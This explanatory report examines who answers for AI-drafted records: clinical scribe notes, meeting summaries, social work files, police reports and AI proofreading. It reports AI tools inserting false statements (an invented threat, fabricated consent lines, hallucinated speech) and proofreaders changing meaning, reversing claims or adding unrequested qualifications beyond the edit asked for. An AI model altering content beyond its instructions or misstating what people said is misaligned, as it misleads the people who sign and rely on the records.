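| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

Accuracy made up 4% of the maximum score, about an eighth as much as a presence in the province. Supply Ontario required vendors to score 371 points in total but set no minimum for any one criterion. The average vendor would still have passed, with 393 points, if it had scored zero for accuracy. The 47 points for clinical format also covered some aspects of quality, such as how well the software transcribed several speakers. But even if all 47 are counted toward accuracy, a product's place on the list depended mostly on other criteria.

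The agency also relied on vendors' word about security and bias. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no independent security report or certificate, and five supplied no assessment of threats or privacy risks. Vendors had to describe their controls for bias but did not have to provide test results, although the auditors warn that scribes may misinterpret people with some accents. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, also noted this reliance on vendors' statements.

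Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* reports that physicians were assured that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". Doctors could still buy another product or none. But a doctor who trusted the approved list had no obvious reason to suspect that most of the products on it had recorded the wrong drug in testing, and so might check too little.

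The auditors recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight in future purchases, with minimum scores. Supply Ontario accepted the minimum scores but considers the current weights appropriate given the mandatory requirements of the first stage. It will require bias test results from vendors in future, and it promised to consider live demonstrations.

OntarioMD had told doctors to review the notes manually, but the software didn't make them confirm that they had. The auditors also recommended that vendors add a compulsory confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether this is feasible. A confirmation would clearly show who accepted the note, but it may do little to improve the note, since a doctor can tick a box without reading.

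The auditors also held up England as an example, because NHS England at the time told organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. Eleven weeks after the auditors published their report, the MHRA confirmed that ordinary scribes aren't medical devices.

### Consent, and the case against Sharp HealthCare

NHS England lets clinicians rely on implied consent to use a scribe for a patient's care, provided they tell the patient at the start of the session. A patient who objects can stop the clinician from using it. If a patient can't make the decision, they may have a representative who can. Otherwise, the clinician must decide what is in the patient's best interests.

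Ahpra says Australian practitioners need informed consent before they record. It warns that recording a private conversation without consent may be a criminal offence in some places. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

*Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, a proposed class action filed in San Diego in November 2025, concerns that requirement. Jose Saucedo alleges that Sharp, a large local health system, used Abridge to record his appointment without his knowledge, and that his medical record contained a statement that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. The claim is about privacy, not an injury from a wrong diagnosis or dose.

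The second allegation is still relevant to who is responsible for a note. If it is true, the record contained a false statement about something the doctor had supposedly done minutes earlier, and nobody removed it before the patient saw it. Clinicians can easily stop reading a sentence that appears in every note. It would be safer for the clinician to enter the patient's answer herself than for software to add a standard sentence about consent.

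NHS England suggests ending a letter with a line saying that a health professional has reviewed it and takes responsibility for the content. The line is useful to a patient or another doctor if it is true. But if a template adds it to every letter, they cannot tell from the line whether anyone reviewed that letter.

Consenting to a recording also doesn't make the patient responsible for finding errors in the note, or mean that she accepts them. In England she can ask for copies of the recording, transcript and notes, which she should normally receive within a month, and the organisation must pause any deletion once she has asked. But if the clinic deleted the recording when the doctor signed the note, she is too late to get it. She can still dispute a diagnosis or a dose, but her memory may be her only evidence that the signed note is wrong.

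### What insurers advise

Insurers and medical defence organisations, which represent doctors in legal disputes, generally tell doctors to assume they will be held responsible for the note. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends most of Canada's doctors, advises them to get the patient's consent and check the scribe's notes for accuracy. Avant, the Australian insurer that collected doctors' reports of scribe errors, gives similar advice. Both have an interest in careful checking because they may have to pay when a member is sued, but that doesn't make the advice wrong.

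Clinicians have reason to read the draft with a future dispute in mind as well as the patient's next appointment. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, rheumatology clinicians complained that drafts often reduced their counselling to a vague mention of "risks", without the particular side effects or what the patient had agreed to. If a patient later says that nobody warned her, the note may be the doctor's best evidence of having warned her, so the omission can harm the doctor even when it doesn't harm the patient.

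Whether to keep the recording is a harder choice, because it could help either side in a dispute, and someone could steal or misuse it. In Ontario in September 2024, a former hospital employee's unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information at a meeting and sent the notes to current and former staff. A clinic should have a deletion policy and apply it to everyone, because a recording deleted just after a complaint will look suspicious whatever the reason.

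### Should the signer take the blame?

There are good reasons to hold the signer responsible. She was at the consultation, knows what she decided, and has the training to recognise a dangerous dose. She is often the last person who can correct the draft before someone acts on it. A named signer also gives patients and colleagues someone to ask.

Being responsible probably also makes the signer more careful, as the model by Huang and colleagues implies. A rule that excused her completely might remove that benefit.

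The best-known criticism comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they used.

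Ben Green makes a related argument about law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms, and concluded from the research that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He argues that such policies can make things worse, because promising human oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets the institution avoid answering for it. He would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

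Under Green's test, a hospital using an AI scribe couldn't list "the clinician checks the draft" as a safety measure until it had measured how many errors its clinicians catch. No hospital in the studies described so far has published that figure for signed notes. The MHRA similarly tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design first, and describes warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction. Telling a busy clinician to check every draft is much like giving her a warning.

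But neither critic was writing about clinical notes. A judge who receives a risk score often cannot tell whether it is right, whereas a doctor who prescribed 5 mg an hour ago has a fair chance of noticing that the draft says "10 mg". Her duty to catch errors is reasonable in that case, but much less reasonable when the draft omits something she has also forgotten, or when she first sees it at the end of a shift along with 19 others.

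Responsibility does most to prevent harm when it falls on whoever could have prevented the error:

- The vendor can stop a scribe from writing up a physical examination after a telephone call, which no clinician should have to correct every day.
- The employer can give clinicians time to read drafts soon after the visit, and can audit signed notes.
- The clinician can say a corrected dose clearly, read the draft and remove what she knows to be false.

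The American Medical Association reasons similarly in its AI policy. It wants liability to encourage prevention of harm by whoever is best placed to know the risks and avert them. If an employer makes doctors use a system in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk, the association wants the employer to be liable. According to Topaz and colleagues, the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons has asked for changes to civil liability law to clarify who is responsible for harm from AI. Topaz and colleagues recommend clear procedures for tracing an error to its cause.

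One objection to sharing liability is that each party may leave the checking to the others. Another is that an injured patient could wait years while a doctor, a hospital and a software company blame one another. England's non-delegable duty partly answers the second objection. The patient can claim compensation from the organisation that treated her without waiting for a decision on whose fault the error was, and the organisation can argue with the vendor afterwards.

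This arrangement gives vendors a reason to improve only if the organisation can recover money from them. If the contract makes the customer responsible for all errors in signed notes, the vendor loses little when a clinician misses one. A trust could instead ask for a maximum error rate, measured by an agreed method, and for compensation when an error comes from a known fault that the vendor has failed to fix. The trust would need the recordings, or at least a sample of them, to prove its case.

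Disciplining signers for every error they miss also gives clinicians a reason to correct errors without telling anyone, and then the vendor and the auditor never learn about the fault. It would be fairer to ask whether a careful colleague, with the same draft and the same few minutes, would have caught the error. If most wouldn't have, disciplining the signer will do little to protect later patients.

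Britain may eventually change how it divides these responsibilities. In December 2025 the MHRA asked for views on how to allocate liability among manufacturers, health care providers and clinicians, and techUK replied that fragmented liability makes developers and users fearful. The government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in health care on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The ten priorities in Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) include stronger accountability and training for the workforce, but the law hasn't changed yet. Much of the programme concerns medical devices, so a scribe that only drafts notes could remain outside its strictest parts.

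## What goes wrong in AI records of meetings, interviews and police encounters, and who answers for them?

In other fields, as in medicine, the person who signs an AI-drafted record usually answers for it, but the person it describes is less likely to read it. A patient can often see the note and object to a wrong dose, while a child in care or a witness who spoke to a police officer may never find out what the record attributes to them. There is less research on these uses than on clinical notes. Most of it measures working time or collects users' opinions, and very little counts errors.

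### Meetings

Meeting assistants transcribe calls on Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams, and many also write a summary with headings for decisions and action items. Governments have also built some. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, mentions Justice Transcribe and Minute, a tool for local authorities from the British government team i.AI.

These tools are well suited to the simplest meetings. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, describes supervision sessions between a social worker and a senior colleague in a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The two used to stop whenever they needed to write down an action, and some staff said that complex meetings lost 30% to 40% of their time this way. Now Magic Notes records the hour-long session and lists the actions, and both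 people can check the list while they still remember the conversation.

Larger meetings leave more room for error. Suppose a charity's managers are discussing their Leeds office. Tom says, "We could close Leeds in June." Aisha objects that nobody has asked the staff. The chair says, "Let's come back to it when we have the costs." A faulty summary might read, "Agreed to close the Leeds office in June. Action: Tom to consult staff."

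That summary turns a proposal into a decision, drops Aisha's objection and gives Tom a task he never accepted. Yet a search of the transcript will find "close Leeds in June" and a mention of asking the staff. Whether a group has agreed often depends on a nod, a tone of voice or who has the authority to decide, and little of that reaches a transcript. A template with a heading for decisions probably adds to the problem, because the model has to fill it. If the software also confuses the speakers, it might attribute Aisha's objection to the chair, making the objection look like a ruling.

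Some assistants can email the summary to everyone as soon as the call ends, before anyone has read it. Mistakes are then caught only if a recipient notices them and replies. If nobody replies, they may all agree with the summary, or none of them may have opened it. The manager of the Leeds office, who wasn't invited, might hear about the "decision" from a colleague and have no way of knowing that it's wrong.

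Responsibility for formal minutes is clearer. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires companies to record minutes of directors' meetings, and minutes authenticated by the chair count as evidence of what happened. A chair who approves an AI draft without reading it could therefore create evidence of a decision the board never took. An easy precaution, as in a consultation, is for the chair to state the outcome aloud before the meeting ends, for example "no decision on Leeds, and Tom will bring the costs in May".

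It is still unclear how often real summaries make such mistakes. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that councils have no detailed information on how transcription tools compare in accuracy or bias.

### Recording without consent

People can't correct a summary they don't know exists. In August 2025 a Californian, Justin Brewer, sued Otter.ai, which makes one of the most popular meeting assistants. The suit alleges that by default Otter doesn't ask the people in a meeting for permission to record, and doesn't tell them it uses the recordings to improve its AI (Michigan Public, 2025).

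Otter replied that it can't be an outsider listening in because it only provides a service to the account holder or meeting host. In August 2026 a federal court let the main claims proceed, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). The judge found it plausible that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, which could make it a third-party eavesdropper under California law. The plaintiffs can also pursue claims under the federal Wiretap Act and an Illinois biometric data law. The court dismissed a claim of unauthorised computer access and ruled that several plaintiffs hadn't adequately shown that they could expect privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The court has not decided whether Otter broke the law.

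A similar suit from July 2026 concerns Granola, which captures sound directly from a user's computer. Other participants may see no sign of it, whereas Otter's assistant can appear in the participant list. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) adds that Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that it can't extract data from a model once training is complete.

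The vendor's use of recordings matters particularly when a lawyer is in the meeting. Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential legal advice out of evidence, but an opponent could argue that the advice stopped being confidential when the vendor received the recording for its own uses as well as the client's. The Otter ruling doesn't decide that question, but it gives lawyers a good reason to switch the assistant off before giving advice.

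### Words that nobody spoke

Sometimes the error is already in the transcript. The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recogniser. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts (roughly 130) contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% (about 50) were harmful, for instance because they added violence or implied a false authority. Whisper invented more text when speakers paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do.

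Researchers have since concentrated on recordings with no speech, where any text at all is an invention. The results vary widely:

| Speech recogniser | Recordings without speech that produced text | After a proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, 2025 test | 40.3% | – |
| Whisper large-v3, 2026 test | 86.9% | 27.3% |
| Whisper small, 2026 test | 72.6% | 14.1% |
| Four other recent recognisers | 25.2% to 35.5% | – |

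*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports the first figure, which comes from Barański and colleagues. The next two come from *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), in which Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted the model's internal signals to suppress invented text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports tests of the other four recognisers on noise. Its own system reduced the rate to 4.5%.

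The same version of Whisper scored 40.3% in one test and 86.9% in another, so the results depend heavily on the choice of recordings. Many of these recordings are unlike a quiet meeting room. Of the 1,810 speechless clips in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 600 were music and only 42 were room tone. These figures cannot be compared with the 1% from 2024, which came from clips of people talking. The problem has not gone away, but a commercial product may use a different recogniser or remove silences before transcription.

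*Calm-Whisper* (2025), which reports cutting invented text in audio without speech by more than 80%, suggests that reviewers can recognise and remove most text invented during speech. That is reasonable if the invented text is gibberish and someone reads the transcript. But when there is no speech, Whisper often writes a repeated acknowledgment. If a chair asks whether everyone is happy with a proposal and nobody answers, an invented "okay" would look normal in the transcript and record the silence as consent.

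### Social work

British social workers have adopted AI transcription quickly. Parker reports that 85 local authorities used one tool last year, and that social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support. The main study of how they use AI transcription is by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body where Parker is an associate director. Its researchers did 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in adult and children's services but also with managers and technical experts. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, and CASCAIDr (2026) dates the fieldwork to between spring and autumn 2025.

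Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. But even the most enthusiastic had seen errors. One draft indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned them. The social worker caught the error and told the researchers that it could have had implications later if she hadn't checked (Professional Social Work Magazine, *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*).

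Other errors got through. One worker had seen wrong names and a conversation about somebody's cat on a child's file because a colleague hadn't proofread the draft properly. In the CELCIS webinar, Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, says irrelevant detail can do harm, for example when a draft dwells on the weather or the family's pets but the important point is that the parents' arguments are distressing the child. Some drafts also described children in such cold language that one social worker called it "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

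Parker points out that a social worker might not spot a slight but persistent gender bias in AI summaries. Each summary could look acceptable by itself, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared many of them.

Language models can also misjudge what a fact means. In 2024 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft documents, and ChatGPT described a doll used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy". *AI is being used in social services* (Maitra, Sleep and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection. ChatGPT correctly included the doll but misjudged its significance, so checking only that the draft mentioned the doll would not have caught the error.

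#### How much checking social workers do

The social workers interviewed had no shared idea of what a proper check involves. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system, while others went through every line and saved no time. None thought that errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen them in their colleagues' records, so at least some must have been wrong about their own. The physicians in Biro's experiment were similarly confident about drafts whose errors they had missed.

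Interviews with 39 people can't establish an error rate. Councils could measure one, but Bruff says their evaluations tend to focus on efficiency, partly because managers have to justify the cost. One manager wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. If the second visit uses the time the tool saves, social workers may have none left to check its records.

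The figures that the British government cited for its favourite example are also all about time. News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026) reports that a pilot in Swindon cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5 hours. On that figure, a social worker could spend an extra half hour checking and still save two hours. The assessment conversation itself fell from 90 minutes to 30. That might be because the social worker no longer stops to write, but a shorter conversation could also miss things.

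In Dumfries and Galloway, staff must edit every note before they copy it into the record system, and their managers then check it. Morgan wants managers to make sure that each record is personal to the child and doesn't look as though AI wrote it. Managers can judge this without having been at the meeting, but a personal note can still be wrong, and they can't tell whether the child really said something unless they have the recording.

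The public cares strongly about whether somebody checks AI notes. In the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which carers in England read about an assessment of someone's care needs. The researchers randomly varied whether the social worker took notes by hand, used AI and checked the summary, or used AI with no mention of a check. Approval fell sharply when no check was mentioned. With a check, people rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for gathering enough information, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. Participants were told only that the social worker had checked the summary, not how long the check took.

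#### Who answers, and who can object

For now, social workers take full responsibility, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that they could face professional or legal consequences for the software's mistakes. Bruff says it is unclear who would be accountable if an AI error led a council to make a wrong decision about someone's care, and asks whether the companies that build the underlying models should bear some of the responsibility. People make much the same argument about doctors who sign AI-drafted notes.

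England now has national guidance on governance, accountability and professional oversight in the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the health department on 20 November and written mainly for local authorities. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said that organisations "must take responsibility" for governing AI and supporting its use. This is a step away from leaving everything to the individual, but the guidance isn't legally binding.

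Rules also conflict between agencies. Some councils have banned AI transcription from statutory work, and some police forces have banned it from their joint meetings with social workers and children because they doubted its accuracy. A social worker may therefore be allowed to use a tool in one meeting but have to switch it off for the next.

The child is usually in the worst position to object to an error in the record. A seven-year-old doesn't read her own case file, and the adults who read it may include a judge deciding where she should live. Morgan mentions adults who ask to see their files years later. By then they may remember that a statement is wrong, but the decisions that relied on it were made long ago and the recording may be gone. Social workers could reduce the risk by telling the child or family the main points of the record soon after the meeting, in words they understand,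 and asking whether anything is wrong. Some people will not want to be recorded. Social workers mentioned children with bad memories of police interviews, and said they wouldn't use the tools with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia.

### Police reports

In the United States, police officers use AI to write reports from their body camera audio. The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, which also makes the cameras. *How AI is being used in police stations to help draft reports* (Duffy and Williams, 2025) describes the process. After an encounter, the officer requests a report, and the software turns the audio transcript into a narrative, which starts to appear within seconds. The officer must fill in or delete the bracketed blanks in the draft before submitting the report, and then signs it.

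An officer has some advantages over a doctor as a reviewer, because she was there and usually has a video to check the draft against. But the software works from sound, so the draft leaves out anything she saw but didn't mention, such as a hand moving towards a pocket. Such a movement can be the most important fact in a use-of-force case.

A police report can influence whether a prosecutor brings charges or a judge keeps someone in jail before trial. In October 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a serious error in a Draft One report about a person with a hidden firearm. The report said that the person had previously threatened a woman's life, but the officer who reviewed the recording heard her say there were "no threats or anything like that". Criminologists Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, explain that police found the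 error while testing the software for faults on an old case. The criminologists conclude that errors can remain even after officers review the reports.

#### Time and quality

Police departments have reported large time savings. In Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took an average of 8 minutes with Draft One, compared with 23 without it, according to KQED. But *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial, found that the software did not make officers faster. Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina, who led the research, said that officers still had to verify the drafts and correct mistakes. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months for a similar reason, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

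The trial is better evidence than the departments' averages, because officers who choose when to use the software may use it for simpler reports. Some departments may still save time, but as with clinical notes, the officer may have barely checked a report finished very quickly.

Evidence on quality is less clear. Axon had 24 outside experts rate about 120 narratives without knowing which ones involved Draft One. Each expert rated ten narratives, and each narrative was rated by two experts. The company's summary, Axon's *Draft One*, reports that the AI-assisted narratives did better on terminology and coherence and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. In a later study, 92 senior officers who averaged 22 years' experience approving reports judged 80 reports, 20 of which began as Draft One drafts. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes these products, counts that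 study among the evidence that the products' benefits may be illusory.

Axon has a commercial interest in its result, but a bigger limitation is that accuracy is not among the five qualities assessed. A narrative containing an invented death threat can still be coherent, use the right terms and sound neutral.

#### Deliberate errors in the draft

Draft One can also insert deliberate errors for officers to find. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a demonstration in Warren, Michigan, where the draft included a statement that the main suspect had cleared himself with an alibi involving a time loop. Officers are supposed to delete this and a handful of other errors before filing the report.

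This is the closest thing in routine use to the planted-error studies in medicine, but the example error is far too easy to spot. An officer can notice a time loop while skimming and still miss a sentence that reverses what a witness said. A better test would change a street name or delete a "not", with a safeguard to correct any errors the officer missed. Warren also requires officers to write at least 10% of each narrative. The police commissioner accepted that AI does most of the writing, but said officers must attest that the report represents their own view of what happened.

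#### The officer in the witness box

Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, told a conference in 2026, "The software does not testify. Your officer is the one who testifies." Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026) reports that he advised departments to be ready to say who wrote the report, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether the department can prove how it was created. He also warned that automation bias may set in after the first few drafts.

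If an officer signs a report containing a fact the AI invented, even an honest mistake can look like a lie on the stand, and a defence lawyer may use it to attack the officer's credibility in later cases too. In litigation over immigration enforcement in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis questioned the credibility of federal agents after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report. She also found differences between official accounts and the video. An appeals court later vacated her injunction because the dispute had become moot, so the case sets no rule for AI-drafted reports.

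### California's SB 524

California passed the most detailed law on these reports, SB 524, in October 2025. Its sponsor was the state's association of public defenders, whose director said in a release from the California State Senate that police narratives too often become "the default truth". Every police agency in the state must have a policy with these requirements:

- *Disclosure.* Each page names the AI program and carries the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence," according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025).
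- *Signature.* The officer who prepared the report signs it to verify that it is accurate.
- *First draft.* The agency keeps the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- *Audit trail.* The agency keeps a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from.

The law also restricts what vendors may do with the data. An analysis for the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial text produced by AI alone, so an agency can't meet the requirement to keep that draft by saving a version the officer has already corrected.

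A later amendment provides that a draft isn't the officer's official statement. Without it, a defence lawyer could treat every correction as a change in the officer's story, and officers would have a reason to leave errors uncorrected.

### What a kept first draft can show

If an agency keeps only the signed report, an outsider can compare it with the video and find mistakes, but can't tell where they came from. EFF claims that Draft One is deliberately built to obscure which parts AI wrote. With the first draft as well, the outsider can work out what happened to each statement:

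| First draft | Signed report | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The officer caught the software's error |
| Wrong | Wrong | The officer missed the software's error |
| Right | Wrong | The officer introduced the error |

Suppose the false threat in the Australian example had reached a signed report. Anyone with only the report and the video might suspect the officer of inventing it. The first draft would show that the software wrote it and the officer failed to remove it, which is a different fault and needs a different remedy.

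Drafts also let an auditor measure how well a whole department reviews AI reports. Suppose an auditor compares 500 first drafts with the footage and finds a serious error in 50 of them. If 30 of those errors are still in the signed reports, the officers missed 60%. An auditor without the drafts would find the same 30 faulty reports, but couldn't tell whether officers had caught hundreds of other errors or almost none. Hospitals could calculate the same figure for the review of AI scribes' notes if they kept the drafts and recordings.

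The comparison has limits. An unchanged draft doesn't show whether the officer read it, so a single report proves little unless the draft contained an error. The comparison also depends on the footage, which may not show everything the officer saw. A law requiring agencies to keep drafts also doesn't ensure that anyone examines them.

A person facing charges may have a lawyer who asks for the draft and compares it with the video. Witnesses and people whom the police stop, question and release usually have no such lawyer. If the report wrongly attributes a threat to one of them, that person may not learn of it until another officer looks up their name.

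## What goes wrong when AI proofreads a text, and who answers for the result?

An AI assistant can fail at proofreading by changing something that was right or by leaving something that was wrong. Proofreading looks like the safest task to give it because the author keeps the original and can see every change, but comparing the versions doesn't reveal the errors the assistant missed.

### How a comparison works

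A comparison program, often called a *diff*, finds the longest series of words that both versions share in the same order. It marks everything else as deleted from the original or inserted in the new version. For example, a proofreader should change "are" to "is" in the invented leaflet sentence "This medicine may cause drowsiness and are not suitable for drivers." The program matches the other ten words, strikes out "are" and underlines "is".

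An AI proofreader might also make one of the other changes in this table:

| Change | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "are" becomes "is" | This medicine may cause drowsiness and is not suitable for drivers. | Corrects the grammar |
| "may" becomes "does" | This medicine does cause drowsiness and is not suitable for drivers. | Turns a possibility into a certainty |
| "not" disappears | This medicine may cause drowsiness and is suitable for drivers. | Tells drivers they can take it |

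The program gives all three changes the same small mark. Someone who reads only the finished leaflet might wonder how a medicine that causes drowsiness can suit drivers, but nothing in the second version indicates that the original included the word "may".

Some changes that look like corrections are errors in context. In a statistical paper, "significant" means that chance is an unlikely explanation, so replacing it with "important" changes the claim. Correcting the grammar inside a quotation changes what a person is on record as saying. A reviewer who compares the original with the proofread version can also miss a changed figure in a moved paragraph, because most programs show the move as one long deletion and one long insertion.

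### Changes to meaning and voice

Language models tend to change more than proofreading requires. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that models asked to correct grammar without limits on their edits routinely make stylistic changes along with the necessary corrections.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and revised after an expert had commented. The team gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five instructions, including one to make only necessary corrections and one to fix the grammar without changing the content.

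The team compared meaning by converting each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when given the two restrictive instructions.

In one draft, a student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that "perhaps" the United States wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", dropped "perhaps", and added a condition about introducing the cars efficiently. The edited sentence gives a reason in favour of the cars but still concludes that the country isn't ready for them.

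It is hard to say how common such reversals are, because an embedding can shift even when only the wording changes. The expert's comments also covered claims and evidence, which conflicts with an instruction to fix only grammar. That conflict probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the models strayed further when they had no comments.

The loss of voice is easier to measure. When told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' own revisions typically changed any class of word by less than 5%. Correcting grammar doesn't require removing a third of the pronouns, and a personal essay without "I" and "we" reads like a report. Writers may not object, though. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who relied heavily on a chatbot to write an essay found the result less in their own voice but were about as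 satisfied as people who wrote alone.

Small models sometimes add text or new mistakes. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025), one response to "I'm fine." was "I'm fien." Another turned the name "Helen Ryan" into a statement that Helen Ryan had edited the text. Comparing the output with the original makes these errors obvious.

Telling the software to leave everything else alone seems to help. The evidence is from computer code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest repair for each. An instruction to preserve the original cut average unnecessary change by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on their scale, and slightly more of the repairs worked. The effect may differ for prose, but the instruction is easy to add.

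### Changes to certainty

What the author asks for can matter as much as which model does the work. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When the request was only to polish a paragraph, none of the models added qualifications that the paragraph didn't support. When the request was to make it hold up under peer review, some of them changed the authors' claims a great deal:

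| Model | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.4% |

A softened claim is weaker than the original or applies only to the settings the authors tested. A retracted claim is explicitly denied in the new text, for example by a statement that the results do not establish it. Asking GPT-6 Astra for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, had nearly as strong an effect.

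Some of this caution improved the papers. Two PhD students checked 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers and agreed that the model had changed 48 of them. Both considered 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. But in a separate check of 60 added qualifications from three models, both judged 36 redundant and three wrong. One unnecessary change cast doubt on a finding that the paper's data confirmed. Unlike the authors, the model had seen only one paragraph and couldn't know what the rest of the paper showed.

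A second AI system is a poor judge of qualifications added in proofreading. When Liao's team removed only these qualifications, AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of ten. Four human readers preferred GPT-6 Astra's plainly polished paragraphs. They found its more defensive ones harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain in them.

These results are more reassuring about plain polishing than those of the essay study. Some of the models were newer and stronger, and the texts came from published papers instead of student drafts. Liao's team also looked mainly for doubts and weakened claims, so its count of added qualifications would not reveal a reversed comparison like the one in the student's essay.

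### Damage that builds up

An author may run the same text through an assistant several times, for example once for grammar, once for length and once for tone. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested repeated editing with tasks that can be undone. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounts into a file for each type of expense and then merges the files back in date order. Perfect editing would restore the original, so any difference in content is damage. The team ran ten such pairs of edits in a row, 20 edits in total, and tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. The table shows how closely the final document matched the original, where 100 is a perfect match.

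| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

About 80% of the damage came from pairs of edits that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's runs had no such failure, so several clean passes are weak evidence that the next one will be clean. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, and a wrong amount in a ledger is harder to notice than a missing line. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of roughly 750 words and 59.9 on documents ten times as long.

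Proofreading should do less damage than this, because the models were much better at making local changes than at reorganising a document. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and the scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months.

Repeated polishing looks much safer. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts ten times each, instructing it to preserve every claim and number. The text almost stopped changing after two or three rounds. A Gemini model compared versions of ten abstracts and found the meaning intact in all of them, but no person checked. This is a weakness because Laban and colleagues found that an LLM judge was poor at detecting small changes in content.

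In Liao's experiment, three rounds of polishing also added no unsupported doubts. But when three GPT models each criticised a paragraph before revising it to meet the criticism, they retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims in the first round. By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

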